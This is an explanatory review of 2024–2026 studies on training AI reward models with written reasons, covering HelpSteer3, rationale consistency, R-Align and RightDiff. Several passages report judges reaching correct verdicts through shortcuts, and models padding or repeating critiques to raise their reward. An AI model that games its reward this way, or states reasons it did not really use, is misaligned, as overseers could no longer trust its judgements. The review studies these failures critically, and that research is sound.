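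The writers who made LAMP's edits had not explained them, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write rationales, guided by five examples from two professional writers. In the version shown in the table, Llama saw a rationale alongside each pair during training but not in the tests, and its average rose by nearly 13 points. When it learned to write the rationale as part of its output, the average was 67.3 per cent, still almost 10 points better than without rationales. LitBench found the opposite effect. Most of Llama's improvement came from Synthetic Mirror and Art or Artifice, which include both human and machine writing and on which the detector also did well. Accuracy on human writing alone remained below chance, so the rationales may have taught Llama mainly to recognise machine prose more reliably. The encoder, which used no rationales, still had the highest average.

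### Asking writers about the model's choices

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the encoder to choose among revisions and had professionals judge the results, a check missing from the experiments with Reddit votes. An editing model produced 20 revisions of each of 100 machine-written drafts, and the researchers discarded any that scored lower than the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision, with three writers assessing each set.

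The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The encoder's preference matched the writers' 66 per cent of the time overall. Agreement with an individual writer was only 55 per cent when two scores differed by half a point or less, but reached 80 per cent when they differed by more than three. This is better evidence than any of the fixed tests that the scores follow something writers care about. However, choosing among 20 revisions is mild optimisation, which is much less likely to exploit a reward model's errors than hundreds of training steps would be. The editing model had also learned from the same LAMP edits as the encoder.

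The researchers also reversed the writers' edits to held-out paragraphs and restored them one at a time. The median score rose by about 0.2 with each restored edit, even though the encoder had never seen a partly edited paragraph. The encoder had evidently learned to respond to individual edits, but each edit also removes some machine prose. Adding deliberately bad human edits would show whether it responds to quality or just to human writing.

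Later the researchers wanted to rank language models against established authors, but the encoder had not fully learned to reward better human prose, so they added 180 paragraphs of human writing to its training data. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a score of 10 and every published paragraph by a student writer 7.5, without judging the paragraphs individually. The retrained encoder then scored award-winning authors above all the language models. This may partly reflect what it learned about particular authors, because the five in the added data also appear in Style Mimic, the source of the test passages.

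Chakrabarty and colleagues' model did much worse in an outside test. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had reward models choose the best of four stories for each of 1,133 prompts. Chakrabarty's model was right 24.0 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25. It may not have learned to judge whole stories, because it was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, which leave little room for plot and character to develop. Another possible explanation is that the test's verdicts were skewed. Four language models supplied most of them before people checked them, and language models tend to like the prose that LAMP's writers had edited out. Asking professional writers to rank the same stories would show which explanation is right.

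## Training on reasons written by human annotators

The writers who edited LAMP's paragraphs did not explain their changes, so a language model had to supply the reasons. Le and colleagues and DynaCF used verdicts from HelpSteer3 for training, and that dataset also contains reasons written by the people who gave the verdicts. In early 2026, two groups at Alibaba trained generative reward models on both the verdicts and the reasons and compared the results with training on the verdicts alone.

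### Who HelpSteer3's annotators were

Nvidia published HelpSteer3 in two parts. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released written feedback on individual answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by the same group, added verdicts on pairs of answers. The 40,476 pairs contain answers by 17 language models to prompts that people had typed to chatbots. Three to five annotators, from a pool of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, judged each pair independently.

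| Subject | Share of pairs | What annotators needed |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46% | No specialist qualification |
| Software code | 22% | Work experience in software engineering |
| Languages other than English | 20% | Fluency in the language |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 12% | A degree in a relevant subject |

Of these annotators, the programmers come closest to the usual meaning of "expert", since they judged the kind of work they had done for a living. An annotator with a degree in a subject may still be unable to find an error in an answer about a narrow part of it. Nearly half of the pairs required no special knowledge to judge.

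For each answer, annotators wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful it was, without mentioning the other answer. They then chose the better answer, rated it from "slightly better" to "much better", and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use language models. The comments on individual answers average 438 characters, about 70 words, so people tended to write near the minimum.

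Some of the reasons came from the instructions. The guidelines told programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, so a complaint about missing comments may show only that the annotator had read the guidelines. Reward models seem to have learned these criteria. A scalar model trained only on the code pairs got 54.8 per cent of coding pairs right on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct and guessing would give 50 per cent. On RM-Bench it scored 94.0 on Easy comparisons, where style favours the right answer, but only 52.2 on Hard ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their annotators weighed readability along with correctness, while both benchmarks score only correctness. If that explanation is right, the model did learn something the annotators cared about, but this did little to help it tell working code from broken code.

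The annotators' weighted kappa is 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers calculated it after keeping only the three annotators who agreed most on each pair and dropping the pairs on which even those three differed widely. The figure also measures agreement on verdicts, not reasons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues observe that people who find an answer equally helpful may still see different faults in it. They saw this when a second group of annotators edited the answers, and many of the early editors ignored the feedback they had received and changed what they themselves thought needed changing.

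### Splitting comments into separate reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned these comments into a test of whether a model gives the same reasons as people. The authors include Alibaba's Qwen team. The paper appeared in February 2026 and at ACL, a leading language technology conference, that July.

The researchers took 250 pairs from each of HelpSteer3's four subject groups. GPT-5 combined the three annotators' comments on each pair into one list of separate reasons. It kept specific faults that the comments supported, merged duplicates, and discarded praise, vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted one another. The researchers checked 93 of the lists by hand. They kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, and the average list has 4.4.

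A model taking the test reads the question and both answers, lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. Another language model compares its list with the human one. It gives each possible match a score s, from 0 if the point is missing, contradicted or too vague, to 1 if both lists make the same point with the same evidence. Rationale consistency (RC) is the average share of the human reasons that the model recovers:

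$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|H_k|}\, \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Here H is the list of human reasons for pair k, and π is a set of matches that uses each human reason and each model reason at most once, so that a single broad remark isn't counted several times. For example, if the model's reason "A ignores the instructions" half-matches two of four human reasons, it adds 0.5 to the sum instead of 1, and 0.125 to the pair's score instead of 0.25.

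In one pair, a user asked for adverts for something called Tips, using the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred answer B, and their comments yielded four reasons:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts.
- A's adverts exceed 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons included the missing name, the excessive length and B's omission, which matched three of the four. The reasons quoted from o3-mini were that B used emoji, labelled its options clearly and stated that its adverts were under 100 characters. None of these matched the four, and o3-mini had apparently accepted the statement about length without checking it.

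The case also shows how much a human reason can depend on how the annotators interpret the prompt. The user did not say whether the limit meant characters or words. None of A's adverts reaches 100 characters without its hashtags. The first has about 95 without them and 120 with them. If the user meant words, or did not count hashtags, the annotators' third reason is mistaken, and o3 earned credit for making the same mistake.

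### What a score of 0.4 means

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 language models, and even the best recovered about 40 per cent of the human reasons. Models with more accurate verdicts usually had higher consistency, but o3-mini scored almost 50 per cent lower on consistency than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash likewise scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

The paper calls a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, and this test gives no evidence of that. A model that lists emoji as a reason may just be bad at judging adverts.

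Two different language models used to do the matching gave almost the same scores to the models they both assessed (R² = 0.983). This shows that the two evaluators follow the instructions in the same way, but not that a person would match the same reasons.

A more serious gap is that the paper does not report what a person would score on this test. That score could be far below 1, because each human list combines three people's comments. Suppose a pair has five faults, and each annotator independently has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning each one. The combined list will contain about four of the five on average. A fourth annotator would then recover 40 per cent of the list, no more than the best models do. If some faults are obvious to everyone, a fourth annotator would do better.

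The existing data could settle the question. The researchers could leave out one annotator's comments, build the list from the other two annotators' comments, and score the omitted comments as if a model had written them. Until someone does this, a score of 0.4 could mean either that the best models miss most of what experts see or that they match it about as well as another expert would. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is easier to interpret because both were scored against the same lists.

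An unmatched reason is not necessarily wrong either. In another pair, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator pointed out that the man's first name was Douglas. GPT-5 dropped this remark from the human list because it did not criticise either answer. When GPT-5 later took the test, it mentioned Douglas Hurd in its own reasons, and this point matched nothing on the list. GPT-5 still scored 100 per cent on the pair, since consistency measures only how many human reasons a model recovers. A false statement therefore does not lower a model's score unless it takes the place of a reason that would have matched.

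### Rewarding reasons along with verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used such lists for training. They converted all of HelpSteer3's comments in the same way and trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters, using GRPO. The reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the second, m is 1 if the model's kth reason matches a human reason and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the human list has four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match. The values of P at those positions are 1 and 2/3, so the reward for a correct verdict is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or 0.42. If the model's fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is 0.16. The model therefore gets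 a higher reward when it lists the annotators' reasons first. A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong verdict.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same two models on the same data with a reward for the verdict alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
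| 14 billion parameters, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| 30 billion parameters, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30 billion parameters, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The gains on JudgeBench are important because HelpSteer3's annotators had no part in it. Its answers are right or wrong regardless of anyone's preferences, so a model can't improve merely by copying these annotators' tastes. Training on their reasons seems to have made the models better at detecting errors. The gains are moderate in absolute terms. If the test had 350 pairs, which is consistent with the percentages, the smaller model got 32 more pairs right and the larger one 22 more. Of those 22, 12 concerned general knowledge and 8 concerned code, and there was no gain in mathematics.

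On RM-Bench, the larger model improved most on general chat, from 68.7 to 74.9 per cent. The paper reports results by subject but not by difficulty level (Easy, Normal and Hard), so they don't show whether the models became better at judging content, less swayed by style, or both.

These gains may not come only from the content of the reasons. With a reward for the verdict alone, GRPO learns nothing from a pair when all eight sampled judgements are correct. A score for the reasons can still differ among those eight, so the model learns from more of the data. Researchers could test how much the experts' reasons contribute by repeating the training with lists written by a language model that has seen only the answers and the verdict. If those lists worked equally well, the benefit would have come from the finer scoring rather than the annotators' knowledge.

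Training on the reasons alone failed. The model learned to produce high-scoring reasons but then gave verdicts that contradicted them. This can happen because the annotators' lists include faults in both answers. A model can find all four faults in the adverts and still choose A if nothing rewards it for weighing them as the annotators did.

The researchers also used the larger reward models to train policies, starting from a model that had learned only basic instruction-following. They scored the policies on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which language models judge the responses.

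| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward model | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Trained on the verdict-only model | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Trained on the verdict-and-reasons model | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The advantage on hard prompts is within the margin of error, but the advantage on creative writing exceeds it. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the creative writing advantage to constraints hidden in the prompts, such as word limits and required elements, which only a careful judge checks. Nobody tested this explanation, though the adverts are a good example of such a prompt.

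### How the rationales changed

The researchers measured rationale consistency again to see whether training had changed the models' reasons. They used HelpSteer3 pairs and 207 new creative writing pairs, for which different annotators had written reasons.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

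Outcome-only training made the models' verdicts more accurate but moved their reasons further from the annotators'. When DeepSeek-R1 sorted the individual reasons by type, the largest change was in those that praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Their share rose from 17.8 to 62.0 per cent with outcome-only training, but was only 0.05 per cent with the combined reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the outcome-only model often picks a winner first and then praises it. Another possible explanation is that the model still compares the answers but has stopped writing the comparisons out, since doing so earned no extra reward.

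Part of the change in consistency may come from how models phrase their reasons. HelpSteer3's lists contain only faults, so "A is well organised" is less likely to match than "B is disorganised", even if both rest on the same observation. In one such case from the paper, the annotators had complained that an answer about a video-game character lacked a "Unique Abilities" section. The untrained model earned credit for saying that the other answer included one, but the outcome-only model earned none for saying that the other answer had all the required sections.

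The outcome-only model scored zero on that pair, although it also correctly identified a misspelling of the character's name in the rejected answer. It scored zero again on a programming question, where it cited an answer's use of a command-line option as a strength, but the annotators said the option does not exist. In the first case the model gave true reasons that differed from the annotators', and in the second it made a factual error, but both zeros lower the average equally.

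On creative writing, the rise from 0.239 to 0.253 over 207 pairs is too small to count as clear progress, so rewarding reasons mainly prevented the decline that outcome-only training caused. Reasons learned from code and factual questions may not apply to essays and fiction, but the small gain could also be due to a difference in format. The creative-writing lists include strengths as well as faults, so a model that had learned to write only about faults would be at a disadvantage even if it understood good writing.

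People also disagree more about this kind of writing. Three annotators judged each of 350 pairs, and the researchers discarded 143 pairs because the annotators disagreed. The annotators also didn't always give the kind of reason they were asked for. They were asked to judge the quality of the writing and not its factual accuracy, but in one comparison of texts about colour vision, their first reason for preferring one text was that the other had factual errors, such as calling a device named Oz "Professor Oz".

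### Correct verdicts without a reason

A judge choosing between two answers can easily be right by luck. Suppose a judge is always correct when it has found a good reason, and otherwise tosses a coin. If it is right 75 per cent of the time, it has a reason for half of the pairs and guesses on the other half. In every 100 verdicts, 75 are correct and 25 of those are lucky guesses, so a third of the correct verdicts have no reason behind them. In general, if the judge's accuracy is a, the share of correct verdicts that are guesses is (1 − a) ÷ a.

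A shortcut makes this worse. If the judge picks the longer answer whenever it lacks a reason, and is right in 60 per cent of those cases, it needs reasons for only 37.5 per cent of the pairs to reach the same accuracy. It then reaches half of its correct verdicts without a good reason, and outcome-only training rewards these as much as the rest.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which another Alibaba group published in January 2026, measured how often this seems to happen. For correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 pairs, it compared the model's critique (its written assessment) with the annotators' comments and counted the critique as flawed if the two had too little in common. The share of these critiques that were flawed is a form of spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reason. The third column below applies the coin-tossing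 formula to each model's published accuracy on HelpSteer3. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Guesses expected among correct verdicts | Flawed critiques among correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 | 22 | 26.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4 | 24 | 33.6 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0 | 54 | 44.2 |

For the two larger models, flawed critiques are more common than coin-tossing would predict, which would fit a judge that falls back on shortcuts. For RM-R1 they are less common, so coin-tossing can't fully explain its results. The researchers found that this model's wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so when it lacked a sound critique it was right only about 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Mistaken reasons may have led it to the wrong answer. On mathematics problems, they found hardly any correct answers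 with invalid reasoning, because a number is much harder to guess than one of two options.

"Flawed" again means different from what the annotators wrote. To check this measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was used to compare the critiques with the annotators' reasons, gave judgments that matched the researchers' labels on 45 of them. It also graded its own critiques, which may be partly why its figure is the lowest in the table.

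The same 49 cases provide some of the most direct evidence that the annotators' comments contain information about the answers beyond what GPT-5 mini worked out on its own. GPT-5 mini agreed with the researchers on only 24 cases when it judged by itself whether a critique was correct, but on 42 when it compared the critique's main points with the annotators' comments.

### A bonus for sound critiques

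The January study adds a score for the critique to the score for the verdict, where the Qwen team multiplies the two:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\, c & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

Here c is 1 if the critique is similar enough to the annotators' comments and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus, up to 1. A lucky guess therefore still earns 1, compared with 0 under the Qwen team's rule. This approach penalizes a model less for giving true reasons that differ from the annotators', but it leaves a larger incentive to guess.

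The similarity measure, F1, is high only if the critique covers most of the annotators' main points and adds few others. An earlier version counted only how many points the critique covered, and the model learned to write too many. Even with F1, the model kept repeating the same critique in long training runs until the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repetition.

At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with the bonus did better than one trained without it on all seven benchmarks. The average gain was about 1.9 points. The paper's averages of 64.8 and 61.6 per cent imply a gain of 3.2, but the seven scores behind the first figure average 63.4. The gain was 2.6 points on HelpSteer3 itself and 2.0 on WritingPreferenceBench, which has trained annotators, but only 0.4 on LitBench, where the verdicts come from Reddit votes.

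The difference was larger when the models selected among answers to programming problems. Without selection, a policy solved 77.1 per cent of the problems in one test. It solved 75.0 per cent when the outcome-only model chose the best of eight answers, and 86.0 per cent when the model trained with the bonus chose. Automatic tests decide whether a program works, so resemblance to the annotators' comments can't account for this gain. The advantage was much smaller in mathematics, at 67.6 per cent against 66.0.

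The bonus also helped when the reward models were used to train policies. Four language models compared answers from a policy trained on each reward model. On average, they preferred the policy from the bonus-trained model 52 per cent of the time and the other policy 39 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. The policy from the bonus-trained model also gave shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result.

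### Extending a limited supply of critiques

Most preference datasets contain no written reasons. To use these datasets anyway, the January study adds an auxiliary model called MetaRM. It takes the question, both answers and a critique, and predicts the reward the critique would receive if there were human comments to compare it with. The researchers train MetaRM on pairs that have human comments, then use its predictions as the bonus on pairs that have only a verdict.

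The reward model's critiques change during training, so a fixed MetaRM gradually becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update MetaRM at every step on new critiques of the pairs with human comments, then use it to score critiques of the other pairs. In the main experiment, 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs (22 per cent) had human comments.

To test MetaRM, the researchers hid the comments for half of HelpSteer3 and used MetaRM in place of the missing comments. This worked about as well as using all the comments. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus on the half with comments and rewarding only verdicts on the other half worked worse than ignoring the comments altogether. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals, but they did not test that explanation.

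Half of HelpSteer3 is still roughly 18,000 commented pairs, and the study doesn't show what would happen with a few hundred. That matters for medicine because clinicians on MedArena had given written reasons for only 153 votes. The test's uncommented pairs also came from the same source as the commented ones. The researchers caution that HelpSteer3's comments may not suit people from other regions or cultures, and the comments might well not suit cardiologists either.

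MetaRM can also learn shortcuts. It outputs one number and learns from critiques that did or did not resemble the annotators', so it may reward critiques merely for sounding like the annotators'. After training, the reward model used words such as "unusable", "critical" and "incorrect" more often than the outcome-only model, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. This could mean that it finds more errors, or only that it has learned to sound severe. To distinguish the two, researchers could take critiques that name a real error, replace the error with an invented one in equally severe language, and check whether MetaRM lowers the score.

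## Training on reference reasons written by a stronger model

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses predictions from MetaRM where human comments are missing. Other researchers ask a stronger language model to write the missing reasons, which it can do for every pair in any preference dataset at far lower cost than an expert.

The stronger model often sees the expert's verdict and has to explain it, so the reason it writes may not be the expert's. Suppose the cardiologist preferred the warfarin answer for its tidy layout. A model defending her choice will probably cite the risk of bleeding, which is the justifying reason and a better one than hers. But the model can also write a fluent defence of her verdict when she clicked on the wrong answer or knew something the model doesn't. A reward model trained on such texts learns what the stronger model would say in favour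 of a verdict, which may not be why the expert gave it.

Generated rationales were used early on to train policies rather than reward models. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) had language models explain the verdicts in existing datasets, because human explanations are expensive. They then added a term to DPO that trains the policy to reproduce the explanation. On one dataset, 3,000 pairs with rationales improved the policy as much as 9,000 pairs without them, as judged by GPT-4o. General rationales, which mentioned qualities such as clarity and conciseness, improved the policy faster than detailed ones. Wrong rationales harmed the policy. A policy trained on rationales shuffled between pairs won less than 1 per cent of comparisons against one trained on the originals, and a policy trained on rationales with their meaning reversed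 won 10 per cent. The content of the rationales therefore mattered, but part of the benefit may have come from learning a general style, since the policy's answers on the same dataset were less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO.

### Two judges with similar accuracy

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warns that a reward model with a higher benchmark score may not produce a better policy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the judges' rationales.

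Of the two generative reward models compared, RRM-32B has 32 billion parameters and was built for judging, while Qwen3-14B is a general language model prompted to judge. RRM-32B was 74.7 per cent accurate on HelpSteer3 and Qwen3-14B was 74.1 per cent accurate. They differed by less than a percentage point on two other tests, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference.

Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one from another model. The policy earned 1 point if the judge preferred its answer and lost 1 point otherwise. An answer much longer than its rival lost automatically, which limited how much the policy could gain by writing longer answers.

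The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as judge but fell with RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues call this drop a collapse, but the plotted averages all lie between roughly 54 and 59 points, so the policy lost only a few points.

The two judges differed much more in the reasons they gave. In the paper's illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is comforting, and the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the comforting answer, but only because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as a share of correct verdicts. They also report a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right:

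$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 59.0 per cent for RRM-32B and 40.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In every 100 pairs, RRM-32B gave about 31 correct verdicts with a matching reason, and Qwen3-14B gave about 44. The difference in spurious correctness was larger on PPE-Preference, at 62.4 per cent for RRM-32B and 36.9 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

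### Where the references came from

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it condensed the annotators' comments on each pair into a single judgement, with instructions to treat their observations as true and follow the majority. These references are based on what people wrote, though Gemini was also told to give objective errors more weight than matters of taste when annotators disagreed.

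The other two tests contain only verdicts. For this one, Gemini received each verdict and had to explain why the preferred answer was better. It was instructed to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the verdict if there were no material differences, so a shortcut can become the reference reason. When Gemini judged the PPE-Preference pairs without seeing the verdicts, it agreed with them only 62.7 per cent of the time. For more than a third of the pairs, it had evidently written a justification for a verdict that it did not reach on its own.

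Gemini also checked the judge's rationales. It picked out the decisive points in the reference, looked for them in the rationale, and passed or failed the rationale as a whole. A vague remark such as "A is more detailed" fails if the reference names a specific fault. Gemini's instructions describe the reference as written by a human expert, even for datasets where Gemini had invented the reason.

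To test the checker, people repeated its task on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs for which Qwen3-14B had given the correct verdict. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs (1 is perfect agreement), which is good evidence that Gemini can tell whether two texts give the same reason. But the people compared the rationales with Gemini's references, so the test does not show whether the references give the annotators' reasons. Showing each reference to the annotators who had judged the pair would have tested that.

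### Training with R-Align

The R-Align training method uses the same kind of check. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes, and 0 otherwise. The Qwen team's reward, described earlier, gives partial credit for each human reason the model recovers, whereas R-Align gives 0 to a judge that finds three minor faults but misses the decisive one.

Gemini was too expensive to check every rationale during training, so the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did it instead. Lai and colleagues trained judges of two sizes with the same data and settings, once with this reward and once with a reward for the verdict alone. They then used each judge to train a policy whose average score was 53.9 before this training. The table gives the judges' HelpSteer3 results in per cent.

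| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8 billion, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8 billion, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14 billion, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14 billion, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training made the larger judge more accurate but its reasons worse, as it did in the Qwen team's experiments with human reasons. R-Align improved both accuracy and reasons, and at each size the policy trained with its judge scored more than 2 points higher than the policy trained with the outcome-only judge.

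The best policy gained 20, 34 and 13 points on three conversation tests but lost an average of 0.8 points on the other five, which cover mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. On the test of following precise instructions, the policy trained with the smaller R-Align judge scored 26.9, compared with 32.0 before training and 30.3 after training with the outcome-only judge. Training with the larger R-Align judge gave better results than training with its outcome-only counterpart on most of the eight tests, but R-Align mainly helped where answers are hardest to check automatically.

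### Whether wrong reasons caused the collapse

Lai and colleagues write that high spurious correctness directly drives the policy's decline. Their main statistical evidence is the correlation between the judges' scores and the quality of the policies trained with those judges. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.947 for fidelity and 0.366 for accuracy.

These correlations cover seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. RRM-32B strongly influences the result because it combined fairly high accuracy with the worst policy. The last two columns below show the correlations without it, recalculated from the published scores.

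| Test | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, six judges | Fidelity, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts the policies better than accuracy does, but the advantage is much smaller and could easily be due to chance. The six judges also come from only two starting models, so they are not six independent cases.

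Outcome-only training doesn't fit the causal claim very well either. It raised the larger judge's spurious correctness from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent, yet the policy trained with that judge was no worse than the one trained with the original judge (59.4 against 59.1). The untrained 8-billion-parameter judge had spurious correctness of 45.8 per cent and still raised the policy's average by about 4 points. If wrong reasons do cause a collapse, they must need to be more common than this or combined with some other cause.

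RRM-32B differs from Qwen3-14B in other ways that could explain the bad policy it trained. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced the RRM family, reports that these judges start from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy it trained. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that policies improve much less when the reward model and the policy have different starting models, even if the reward model scores well on its benchmark. Its experiments used other model families, but if the finding applies here, RRM-32B would be expected to train a worse policy regardless of its rationales. A fairer test would use two judges built from the same model, with similar accuracy but very different spurious correctness.

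The proposed mechanism also has a gap, because the policy never sees the judge's rationale and learns only whether its answer won. A bad rationale can harm the policy only if it comes with bad verdicts on the policy's own answers. A judge that praised bullet points but always chose the more comforting answer would train a comforting policy. Lai and colleagues could have tested their explanation more directly by asking people to judge answers from late in training, then checking whether RRM-32B's verdicts had become less accurate on them.

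The comparison between R-Align and outcome-only training is stronger evidence because only the reward differed. It shows that rewarding agreement with the references can produce a better teacher, but better reasons may not be the only cause. The references also show the judge which facts a more capable model considered decisive, which may have improved its verdicts. At 14 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 92.0 per cent with R-Align and 88.1 per cent with outcome-only training.

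### When one model writes and checks the references

Using Gemini both to write the references and to check rationales against them could favour judges that reason as Gemini does. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias when models judge answers. They trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. When GPT-4o and Gemini were compared, each judge gave the model trained on its own answers a win rate 24 to 28 per cent higher, on average, than the mean of the two judges' rates. There was almost no such effect between GPT-4o and Llama. The experiment did not test rationales, but an R-Align judge is in a similar position to those small models, because it learned from Gemini's references and Gemini then checked its reasons.

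Gemini 3 Pro itself had the lowest rates of spurious correctness in Lai and colleagues' tests, at 5.6 per cent on HelpSteer3 and 1.6 per cent on PPE-Preference. These rates partly measure how consistently Gemini explains the same verdict. But that consistency cannot account for all the results, since the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had low rates on HelpSteer3, at 11.7 and 12.5 per cent.

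Lai and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several valid reasons for preferring one response in a pair. They argue that this matters little in practice, because strong models tend to agree with the references. But strong models could agree with one another and still miss what experts noticed. On the Qwen team's test, which also used HelpSteer3, the best models recovered only about 40 per cent of the annotators' separate reasons. That test is more demanding, since R-Align checks only for the decisive points, but the contrast is a reason not to treat agreement among language models as agreement with people.

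An outside test of the smaller R-Align judge was less favourable. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared R-Align with a method of their own and measured the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 at 70.4 per cent. When they also presented each pair in the opposite order and required both verdicts to be correct, the figure fell to 56.7 per cent. The order of the answers evidently affected the verdict on many pairs, though position is not a good reason to prefer an answer. The judge was still better than the untrained Qwen3-8B, which scored 53.6 per cent on the stricter measure.

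### RightDiff

Chen and colleagues tried to stop the stronger model from simply defending a verdict. In RightDiff, a large Qwen model acts as teacher and never sees the verdict while it writes. It works in four steps:

1. It lists up to six differences between the answers, quotes evidence from both, and marks each difference as material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria, without access to the full answers.
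3. It compares the answers on each criterion and records a winner or a tie.
4. It weighs these results and picks the better answer.

In the warfarin example, the warning about bleeding would be a material difference and the headings would be an immaterial one. The criterion might be whether the answer accounts for the patient's other medicines. Answer A would win on that criterion and then overall.

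Hiding the answers in the second step offers only partial protection. The list of differences describes what each answer does and quotes both, so the teacher can still work out which one it prefers. In the first step, the teacher sees both answers in full and decides which differences are material, so it can mark the strengths of an answer it already prefers as material. The published experiments vary the reward but don't compare criteria written with the answers visible and hidden, so the benefit of hiding them is unknown. The trained judge sees both answers throughout.

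Discarding the pairs on which the teacher disagrees with the recorded verdict avoids a problem with R-Align, where the teacher invents a defence for a verdict it would not have given. But it also removes the pairs from which the model could learn most from an expert's knowledge. If a cardiologist chose an answer because of a drug interaction the teacher didn't know about, the teacher would probably pick the other answer and the pair would be discarded.

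Qwen3 judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters first imitated 50,000 of the teacher's judgements. Chen and colleagues then used GRPO on 5,000 harder pairs, which the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. The reward multiplies a score of 1 or 0 for the verdict by the share of the reference points that the judge recovered:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matches}} s$$

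Here K is the number of reference points, and s is the quality of each match, from 0 to 1. The formula resembles the Qwen team's, but only the judge's first K claims count. Suppose there are four reference points and the judge makes eight claims. If its first four claims include two full matches, one half match and one miss, the reward for a correct verdict is 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.63. The last four claims don't affect it. When the researchers removed this limit, the average number of differences the judge listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

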